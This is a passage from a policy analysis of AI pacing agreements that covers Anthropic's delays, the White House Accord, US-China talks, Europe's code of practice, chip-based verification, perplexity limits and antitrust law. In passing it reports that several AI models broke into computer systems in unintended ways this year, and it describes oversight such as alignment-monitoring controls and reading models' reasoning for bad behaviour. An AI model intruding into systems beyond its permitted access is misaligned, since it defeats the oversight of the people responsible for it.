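- MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close. Tech Trenches notes that this forced index funds to buy the shares.
- Over the preceding weekend, there had been rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated, but such a rumour could attract investors.

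The shares had been trading for only eleven days, and their price was still unstable. Anthropic sold them at $83, and they opened about 34% higher on their first day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Even after the jump on 30 November, they were about $5 below that opening price. The jump is decent evidence that investors did not panic at a six-week delay, but it cannot show how they would react to a six-month delay.

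Anthropic was more cautious when it wrote for investors. EconoTimes reports that its prospectus warns that safety measures may slow its capability gains relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth. NDTV adds that training pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes an earlier draft, in which Anthropic said that the returns on its safety spending were unclear but that it believed the market would reward reliable and secure systems. Companies list many possible misfortunes in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these passages show that a loss of revenue is plausible but don't measure it.

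A rough calculation suggests how large it could be. Anthropic's sales grew by about 45% between the second and third quarters, to $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Suppose new models caused all this growth, and a six-week delay moved the whole growth path back by six weeks. At any given time, sales would then be

$$1-1.45^{-6/13}\approx 16\%$$

lower than without the delay, because a quarter has 13 weeks. That is about $2.6 billion a quarter at the third-quarter level. The real loss should be much smaller, since Anthropic can keep improving and selling existing models while it waits. Still, the assumption is not absurd. The prospectus says that new models drive customers' usage, and so revenue.

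Recent sales figures would not show most of this loss. If Anthropic starts training a model in January instead of November, the delay cannot affect sales until the date Anthropic would otherwise have released the model, probably months later. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did badly in the third quarter compared with OpenAI, even though OpenAI paused some of its training during those months. He attributes this mainly to the practical quality of Anthropic's models, and mentions that Astra was impressive. OpenAI had done most of the work on Astra before its pauses, so third-quarter results also show little of the pauses' effect.

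These two companies may also have been unusually able to afford a delay. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A developer with only three months of cash left could not safely wait six weeks. Companies that considered and rejected a delay also had no reason to announce it, so the public cases probably make restraint look easier than it is.

The clearest loss to an early mover came from a customer rather than a competitor. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on how the Pentagon could use its models. According to CNA, the Defense Department then labelled the company a national security risk and barred it as a supplier. Anthropic kept the restrictions despite this penalty. A framework that relies on large customers to reward careful developers is vulnerable because a very large customer might penalize them instead.

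### Why the surviving duties are small

Some analysts told Wang and Soni in September that no leading developer would slow down if that risked giving rivals an advantage. Events since then contradict the strongest version of that claim. But the duties still in force take weeks rather than years to carry out, and the companies can end them when they choose.

Faster research can outweigh delays of this length. METR examined Anthropic's internal data this autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. A company that worked twice as fast but stopped completely for six weeks of the year would still make about 77% more progress than the year before. The uncertainty range for METR's estimate is 1.3 to 3 times, according to Tech Trenches, and at the low end the same stoppage would leave a gain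 of only 15%.

Long-term contracts make longer delays more expensive. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's committed infrastructure spending at $900.9 billion, and CNA notes that the company must make many of these payments even if it does not use the capacity. During a short pause, it could use idle chips to serve customers or do safety research, but it would struggle to keep doing so for a year without income from new models. The newsletter Memorandum argues that a developer that stopped buying computing power would lose customers and staff, and eventually the ability to do safety research.

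Customers also put pressure on everyday safeguards. In early September, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it. Anthropic instead advertised fewer interruptions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic said its updated models would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions, and some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. This could be an improvement if the earlier safeguards mostly blocked harmless requests, but the figures don't measure how many dangerous requests the new safeguards miss. Either way, a developer can use fewer interruptions as a selling point against a more cautious rival.

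The most revealing case may be Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve the next one. Safety and security work is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work, and that the company has not said that anyone will check which projects used the new model.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The 60–90 days that Amodei wants from everyone would interfere with that plan much more than the two weeks Anthropic has so far accepted on its own. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators by itself but expects the rest of its pacing proposals to apply across the industry. Such inspection does little to slow the company down.

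## Which states and companies stay outside, and what that costs

Anthropic's pacing proposals depend on companies and governments that have not agreed to them, because Anthropic wants them to apply to the whole industry and eventually to China. These companies and governments have different reasons for staying out, so a reward that attracts one may not attract another.

### Four reasons to stay out

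Some holdouts fear that a rival will develop advanced AI first. They may accept that the technology is dangerous but think it would be worse for the rival to get there before them. Cheaper insurance won't change their minds. They need to see the rival holding back too, or to have a lead long enough that they can slow down without losing it.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow AI development. None had a clear answer. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks the fear of falling behind persists because people keep finding new measures on which China seems to be winning. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into frontier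 models. If Qian is right, export controls could lengthen the American lead for years without making the government any more willing to slow down.

Other holdouts doubt the danger. They might still accept a light obligation in return for a discount, but they will see a burdensome one as pointless until an accident or a convincing test result changes their minds.

A third group distrusts the people who write the rules. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Such governments are more likely to join a framework that they helped write and that guarantees them access to the technology.

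The remaining holdouts cannot afford to comply. Chatham House says most developing countries have no frontier AI of their own and depend on technology from the United States or China, so many prioritize access to chips and data over regulation. Supervising AI companies is expensive even for rich countries. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for its first two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major developers spend in a week. Shared tests and easier terms for small members would help.

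### What Washington rejects and accepts

The American government has the first two motives. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, according to Roytburg, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was a sufficient guardrail. In November he called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", VOA reports. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, puts more emphasis on the race, saying American developers must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

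The administration accepts voluntary measures at home. Officials met the signatories of the White House Accord on 3 December, and *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes at length from the White House statement that followed. The statement repeats the deadlines for auditors and internal controls. It also says that by the end of December the companies will announce a roadmap for technical controls that monitor their models' alignment. These controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as several did this year. The companies have not yet given a date for putting the controls in place.

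Trump may be growing less sceptical. On 20 November he said that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would set up "joint guardrails", because the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details and was under pressure from a growing number of technology outages in the United States. That would fit the idea that accidents persuade doubters, although he may also have wanted a result to announce from his trip to Asia.

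### What Beijing proposes

In public, China sounds much more favourable to global rules. Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role, as The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports.

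China also launched its own organisation in July, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg says China presents it to the developing world as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. Chatham House says many of those countries want something close to this, so an American-led club that offered chips in return for safety duties would be competing with an organisation that might ask for less.

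Some Chinese companies have also joined voluntary safety arrangements. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and MiniMax joined later. METR found that 12 signatories had published a safety framework by 2025, but neither company was among them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed a separate set of commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models for risks, protect data and be more open about safety. Like most American signatories, these Chinese companies did not promise to slow down.

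Beijing is willing to talk about safety but still distrusts American motives. Before the September summit, Chinese commentators argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). They also expected America to tighten its controls whatever happened. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the two presidents met again. The timing was poor because Beijing already suspects that safety rules are a way to hold China back.

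### The dialogue from New York to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments began planning formal talks on AI in the spring. Beijing confirmed the talks in May, and South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both sides were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI.

On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi adopted the idea at the White House later that week. The American fact sheet promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*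 (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other.

According to The Express Tribune, Bessent then said later talks could also cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November he added that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

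Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Chinese foreign ministry said both leaders favoured cooperation on AI, but EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in the ministry's account.

The most concrete result was an oral agreement between the presidents. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, but VOA reports that the written statements released after the talks did not mention this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work, how anyone would monitor it, or which operations count as major. The agreement extends an understanding from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use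 nuclear weapons.

Neither side agreed to slow down. Bessent said the two countries would continue to compete and that the military understanding was unrelated to that competition. The dialogue therefore does not expand coverage. It could still make a later agreement easier, because two governments that test models in similar ways could more readily agree on a threshold, and a working incident channel would give each some practice in trusting what the other says.

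Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. George Chen, a consultant, thinks progress is much easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls, and that the two sides may start there to build trust (quoted in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### Who signed the European code

Companies can sign all, part or none of Europe's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models, who must assess severe risks and report serious incidents.

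OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the EU's full code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, the law it was meant to explain. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright rules in particular. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

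xAI's partial signature is the most useful of these cases for anyone designing a framework. xAI is not known for caution, but it accepted the duties aimed at catastrophic risk and rejected the ones about training data. If the Commission had offered the code only as a whole, it might have lost xAI's agreement on safety because of a dispute about copyright. Designers who want a framework to cover dangerous systems widely should probably include few duties beyond those aimed at catastrophic risk.

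Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 for all companies. The code is only one way to show compliance, so Meta has to use other means, as does xAI for the transparency and copyright rules. The Commission said that companies outside the code could expect more requests for information, and under the Act it could start fining them in August 2026. Signing therefore saved a company some trouble with a regulator it would have to deal with anyway. A purely voluntary framework cannot offer that benefit, so the code's long list of signatories is weak evidence of how many companies would join one.

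Even so, Chatham House calls the code highly contested and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. Governments that wanted to protect their own companies could push the Commission to ask for less.

In September 2026, both Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord. The Accord is less detailed than the code and carries no fines, which is probably enough to explain why they signed. But signing is also what one would expect from companies that distrust European regulators more than they object to audits. Neither company is generally opposed to joining such frameworks, and each may join or refuse depending on who wrote the rules and what else they contain.

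### Models that nobody can take back

Many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Xiaomi, Zhipu and MiniMax. Meta and Mistral also publish some of their models. Several of these companies are small. Qian notes that DeepSeek had about one-twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, so a duty that occupies 50 people at Anthropic would be a much heavier burden for DeepSeek.

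Once a developer puts a model's weights online, people copy the files to their own computers and to other websites. The developer can delete the original, and a court can order a website to remove its copy, but neither step removes copies on private disks, which work without any contact with the developer.

A user with the weights can also train the model further. Removing its learned refusals takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to create it, so its developer's safeguards may not last long. Even if nobody changes the weights, the model can become more dangerous after release as people write better software for it to use.

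The date on which an open-weight developer joins a framework is unusually important. Suppose one publishes a dangerous model in March and joins in June. Coverage rises in June because one more developer has taken on the framework's duties, but the March model stays outside them permanently, as does every model that others derive from it. A closed developer in the same position could bring its March model under the new rules by restricting access.

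The largest models need several expensive servers to run, so their files are of little use to someone with only a laptop. But a criminal group could probably afford to rent servers for a few days, which costs far less than training a model.

### How far behind the holdouts are

If a holdout's models were ten years behind, its absence would hardly matter. The cost of its absence therefore depends on the holdout lag.

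ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates each model by its public release. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the gap because American companies often keep their best models for internal use for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a similar estimate from Amodei, who wrote in November that American developers are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch found a smaller gap between open and closed models in October 2025, when it put open-weight models from all countries about three months behind the best closed ones on average.

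These averages combine skills with different lags. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers are closest in agentic coding, where a model writes and runs software by itself. An American company can hide its model's reasoning from customers, but it cannot easily hide the code and commands the model produces. A Chinese developer can collect these, test which ones work, and train its own model on the successes. Cyberattacks and automated AI research also depend on coding, so the lag may be shortest in the most dangerous capabilities.

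ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be 13–14 months behind if their developers could not learn from American models. The estimate builds on a calculation by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP says the leading American developers should be about 13 months ahead because they have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones. It estimates that copying from American models' answers closes about half of that gap.

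IFP's figures imply that computing power matters less than one might expect. A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for a little over three months of the 13-month American lead. If American developers gave up half their computing power, they would lose only about three months of that lead.

These estimates also suggest how much of their lead American developers would lose by pausing for six months. A Chinese developer working entirely alone would close the gap from 13 months to 7. If copying always recovers half of the remaining gap, the actual lag falls from 6.5 months to 3.5, so the United States loses three months of lead. If copying is always worth 6.5 months, the lag falls to two weeks. The first assumption seems more realistic, because a developer that has nearly caught up has less to copy, but nobody has tested it during an actual pause.

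If American companies instead keep developing at the same pace but release each model six months later, Chinese developers lose about six months of recent models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects the true gap between the two countries to stay the same or widen. The drawback is that American companies still advance as fast as before internally, so the delay protects the public from new models but does not slow the development that safety researchers have to keep up with.

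### Where the work could go

Members' restraint might also help holdouts directly, if work, staff or customers move to them. Economists who study climate policy call this leakage. Suppose a share $\ell$ of the risky work that members give up moves to non-members, and it is $k$ times as dangerous there because nobody is taking precautions. The framework then reduces the total danger only if

$$\ell k<1$$

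Suppose a framework removes all the danger from work done inside it, but work that moves outside becomes three times as dangerous as before. Total danger then falls by 40% if a fifth of the work moves outside, but rises by 20% if two-fifths does.

The July attack on Hugging Face is a small example. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that when his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, their safeguards blocked the requests. The team used a Chinese open-weight model instead, Roytburg reports. Security experts who have the same experience may keep a Chinese model ready, and losing these customers would be especially bad for a safety framework. The closed models' developers could reduce this problem by placing fewer restrictions on verified defenders.

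A general slowdown might not send many customers to China. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue but does not think Chinese developers would necessarily gain it. A customer that delays buying a better model can keep using the one it has, and many companies and governments would hesitate to send their data to a Chinese supplier.

Staff seem even less likely to move to China. Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom still did in 2025. Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and their shortage of chips leaves researchers less free to try out ideas. But these figures come from a period when American companies were racing. A framework that rationed computing power for research would remove one reason to stay in America.

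A researcher who dislikes a pause would more likely join another American company that hasn't agreed to one, since this would not require a visa or a lower salary. The same job market that drives Amodei's Race to the Top could work against a careful company, because some candidates want to work wherever the next model is coming soonest. A pause would largely prevent these moves if all the American developers joined it, but not if only one or two did.

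Companies could also move their training runs to countries that have not joined. Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. He was talking about investment and had not explained how he would enforce this, but such a rule would make it harder for American developers to escape a domestic framework. It would not stop foreign companies from building in those countries.

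## Whether members can check one another and may lawfully agree

A company could secretly move a training run to a country outside the framework. The other members have to decide whether to keep their own promises without knowing what it is doing, and a cautious member will assume the worst. OpenAI complained of this uncertainty when it described its September pause.

A small increase in confidence can change a member's decision. In the six-company pact described earlier, a member that gave each of the others a 90% chance of complying would not hold back, but it would if it put the chance at 93%.

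Inspection can supply that confidence by making cheating less profitable. Suppose a company that secretly breaks a joint pause gains $2 billion for every month it keeps going. When the others find out, they resume racing and it loses $6 billion. If inspectors have a probability *h* of catching it in any month, it keeps going for 1/*h* months on average, so its expected gain in billions of dollars is

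$$\frac{2}{h}-6$$

With a 5% monthly chance of detection, the company expects to gain $34 billion from a violation. At 25% it expects to gain $2 billion, and at 50% it expects to lose $2 billion. The numbers are invented, but they show that inspectors can deter a violation without catching it immediately. In this example, they would have to catch it in less than three months on average.

### The White House Accord

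The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the best current test of whether leading developers will let anyone check them. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Infosecurity Magazine reports that "super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI, and that he ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day. The Accord therefore applies to today's frontier models as well as to any that might greatly surpass people.

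It asks each company for four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
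- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

National Law Review points out that banks and other regulated companies already use similar layers. But the Accord has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. It doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test, or what the board must do about a serious problem. The companies don't have to publish the audit reports, so a rival may learn only that an audit took place.

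Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to watch over it, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

On 3 December, officials and companies agreed on the first deadlines. The White House statement, as quoted by CNA, is worded more strongly for some steps than for others.

| Step | Deadline | Wording |
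|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
| Announce a process for introducing controls that monitor alignment | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | The signatories "committed" |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Each company "will aim" to |

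The first three are commitments, but the board review is only an aim. The order is a little odd, because companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due. The board committees could meet on the day the standards take effect, when they would have little compliance to review. None of the deadlines is for a completed audit.

The Accord tests inspection much better than it tests pacing, because none of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work while the company trains its next model as quickly as it can. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and they could discuss a common pace at those meetings if the law allowed it.

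### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a company all year, and so depends less on what the company chooses to show than an auditor who visits once a year. Under Anthropic's terms, evaluators from an organisation such as METR would get desks, badges, company computers and about as much access as Anthropic's internal risk teams, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could speak to employees directly and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding merely because it made the company look bad.

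Evaluators would report incidents as they happen, assess how models behave and check whether staff follow the safety rules. Holland & Knight observe that a company can admit evaluators without coordinating with its competitors, so this form of checking raises fewer legal problems than a joint slowdown.

Amodei compares these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. But a bank supervisor reports to a regulator that can order the bank to change, while an embedded evaluator can only publish criticism. If Anthropic ignored the criticism, customers, employees and legislators would have to press it to change.

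Infobae's account of the terms doesn't say who pays the evaluators. Even under the law Anthropic proposed in June, a developer would have to hire at least one independent evaluator itself, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. An evaluator paid by the company it evaluates has a financial conflict of interest, as the Accord's auditors do. California's new auditing rules reduce this conflict but don't remove it. Members of a framework could instead pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign the evaluators.

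OpenAI promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment, and by 4 December it had announced what Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, calls "at least some form of embedded evaluators". If one organisation worked inside both companies, it could tell each that the other had paused without revealing either company's research. It would still have trouble finding work that a company hid, so members would also want evidence that doesn't depend on on-site access.

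### Chips and data centres

Computing power can provide some of that evidence, because frontier training needs many advanced chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, describe how states could use the chips for verification. In their proposal, each AI chip would have a second processor beside it, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could prove what the chip had been doing or make it follow agreed rules in future.

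Governments would need to trust the device even if they didn't trust one another. They could review an existing design or develop a new one together. Two hostile blocs could also each supply a processor, with the device locking down whenever the processors' outputs differed. A hidden weakness in one bloc's processor would then be of little use unless the other's had a matching one. Duplication would add overhead, but Aarne and Petrie think that an increase from 5% to 10%, for example, would not ruin the proposal.

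An international body would oversee production and keep a register of chip factories, powerful chips and data centres. National intelligence agencies would look for violations, much as they now do with nuclear weapons technology. The body would also examine a random sample of finished devices. If it tests a share *s* of them, its chance of finding at least one of *n* compromised devices is

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

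Testing a random one in a thousand devices gives a 63% chance of exposing a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. If 10,000 are compromised, the chance is above 99.99%. Random testing is therefore best at detecting cheating on the scale of a frontier training run.

Aarne and Petrie accept that some people could still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but think the system could probably govern the most powerful models anyway. Small leaks might be tolerable because defection is easier to deter when there is less to gain from it. In the earlier example, if hardware checks limited a defector to a tenth of its chips, and its gain fell in proportion, it would earn $0.2 billion a month instead of $2 billion. Inspectors could then deter it with a monthly detection rate of just over 3%, down from 33%.

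This is still mostly a proposal. The register would have to include powerful chips made without the new device, and the chips already smuggled into China would leave a gap in it from the start. Monitoring chips also can't detect improvements to a developer's algorithms, which may let it build a better model with the same computing power.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare the models themselves. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* sets out his proposal to use perplexity, the measure of text prediction that OpenAI now publishes for its own models. To calculate it, a model reads a document in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. If it gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities $p_1$ to $p_N$, its log-perplexity is

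$$\ell=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A lower score means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, $e^{-\ell}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. Small changes in the score have accompanied large changes in what models can do.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
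| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A more recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Models still to come | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is finding a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he has not proposed a number for the limit or a date for agreeing on one.

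He acknowledges that developers' scores are hard to compare, partly because their models split text into different tokens. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, and the negative logarithms of their predicted probabilities add up to 800 for each. If one model splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their scores per token are 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing by the number of letters instead would fix this, but developers also train and test on different data. OpenAI's published scores were measured on its own internal code, so a competitor could not reproduce the test without OpenAI's help.

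Perplexity also misses progress after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason before they answer. A limit based only on perplexity would have done little to slow that progress.

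The other two weaknesses make it hard to choose a number. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous task, so a limit of 0.70 might be far too high or needlessly low. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the best possible score. As models approach that score, smaller improvements in perplexity may bring larger gains in ability.

Even so, perplexity could be useful alongside other tests. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks it is a much better guide than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently. Members would still need someone independent to run the test, such as an embedded evaluator using text that none of the developers had seen.

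### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

An agreement to stop at a certain perplexity might work well and still be illegal. Suppose two AI companies each spend $10 billion a year competing with each other. If they agree to halve their spending, each saves $5 billion, while their customers pay the same subscription for models that improve more slowly. Companies might make this agreement because they fear a catastrophe or only because they want to save money.

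The main American law against such agreements is the Sherman Act, which prohibits contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts apply it in two ways. Some agreements, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output, are illegal *per se*, whatever their benefits. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

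A court that placed a pacing agreement in the first category would probably reject any safety justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code of ethics prohibited competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would endanger public safety, and the Court rejected this defence.

Companies may have a better chance of lawfully agreeing to slow down if the slowdown is part of a wider collaboration. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the law protects them as ancillary restraints, meaning restrictions that support a legitimate joint project. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* quotes him alongside John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies have hurt their case by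 what they have said. He thinks they should have emphasised joint safety protocols and treated any delay as a consequence.

On 18 September, four subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that the companies largely coordinated on 12 September, when the leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI endorsed Amodei's essay. The subscribers argue that rivals cannot lawfully agree to stop competing just because they consider the race unsafe.

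The plaintiffs have not proven their case, and publicly agreeing with an essay is very different from contracting to slow down. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs object to "collective restraint" as a substitute for each company taking responsibility for itself. They do not deny that AI development should slow.

A company can lawfully pause on its own, but models of the race suggest that pausing often benefits a company only if its rivals pause too. If a company publicly offers to pause on that condition, a court might see the offer as an invitation to form a cartel.

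### The proposed exemption

Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Officials would only have to permit the talks, not take part. By October, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption from antitrust liability that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

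The companies may not need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who leads it now, invited any developer with a specific concern to discuss it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver. The three companies were also reportedly planning an industry standards body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

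These arguments are persuasive when applied to sharing test methods, software vulnerabilities and incident reports. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyberattacks. But according to Mondaq, that statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. So even if Lehane is right that companies may talk about safety, Amodei could still need permission for an agreement to slow down.

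The other objection is the fear of regulatory capture discussed earlier. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Congress could reduce this danger by limiting an exemption to specified safety measures, giving it an expiry date and letting officials attend the companies' meetings.

Official guidance would be easier to obtain than an exemption but would protect companies less. Regulators can say which agreements they do not intend to challenge, but only Congress can create a new exemption, according to Mondaq. Customers and state governments could still sue over an agreement that federal regulators had approved, although a court might find the guidance persuasive.

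In December 2024, the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, and regulators had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. One research group suggested a threshold of 25% of the market for joint research and development, which a pact among the leading developers would probably exceed.

A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid much of the problem, because companies would be obeying Congress instead of agreeing among themselves.

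### Clearance in Europe

American permission would not protect the same companies in Europe. EU competition law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development. It exempts agreements that promote progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefits, but companies have to judge for themselves whether they qualify. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. She adds that the only safe harbour it has since created for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability, and that nobody had asked it to clear an AI pacing agreement.

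Clubic reports that the Commission also fined several carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to reduce emissions beyond the legal requirements. The companies had been working together on technology to reduce them. An AI framework would run a similar risk if its members treated a common safety standard as a maximum. It would be safer to set a minimum and leave each company free to test its models more thoroughly or wait longer before releasing them.

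## How fast such regimes spread and how much time is left

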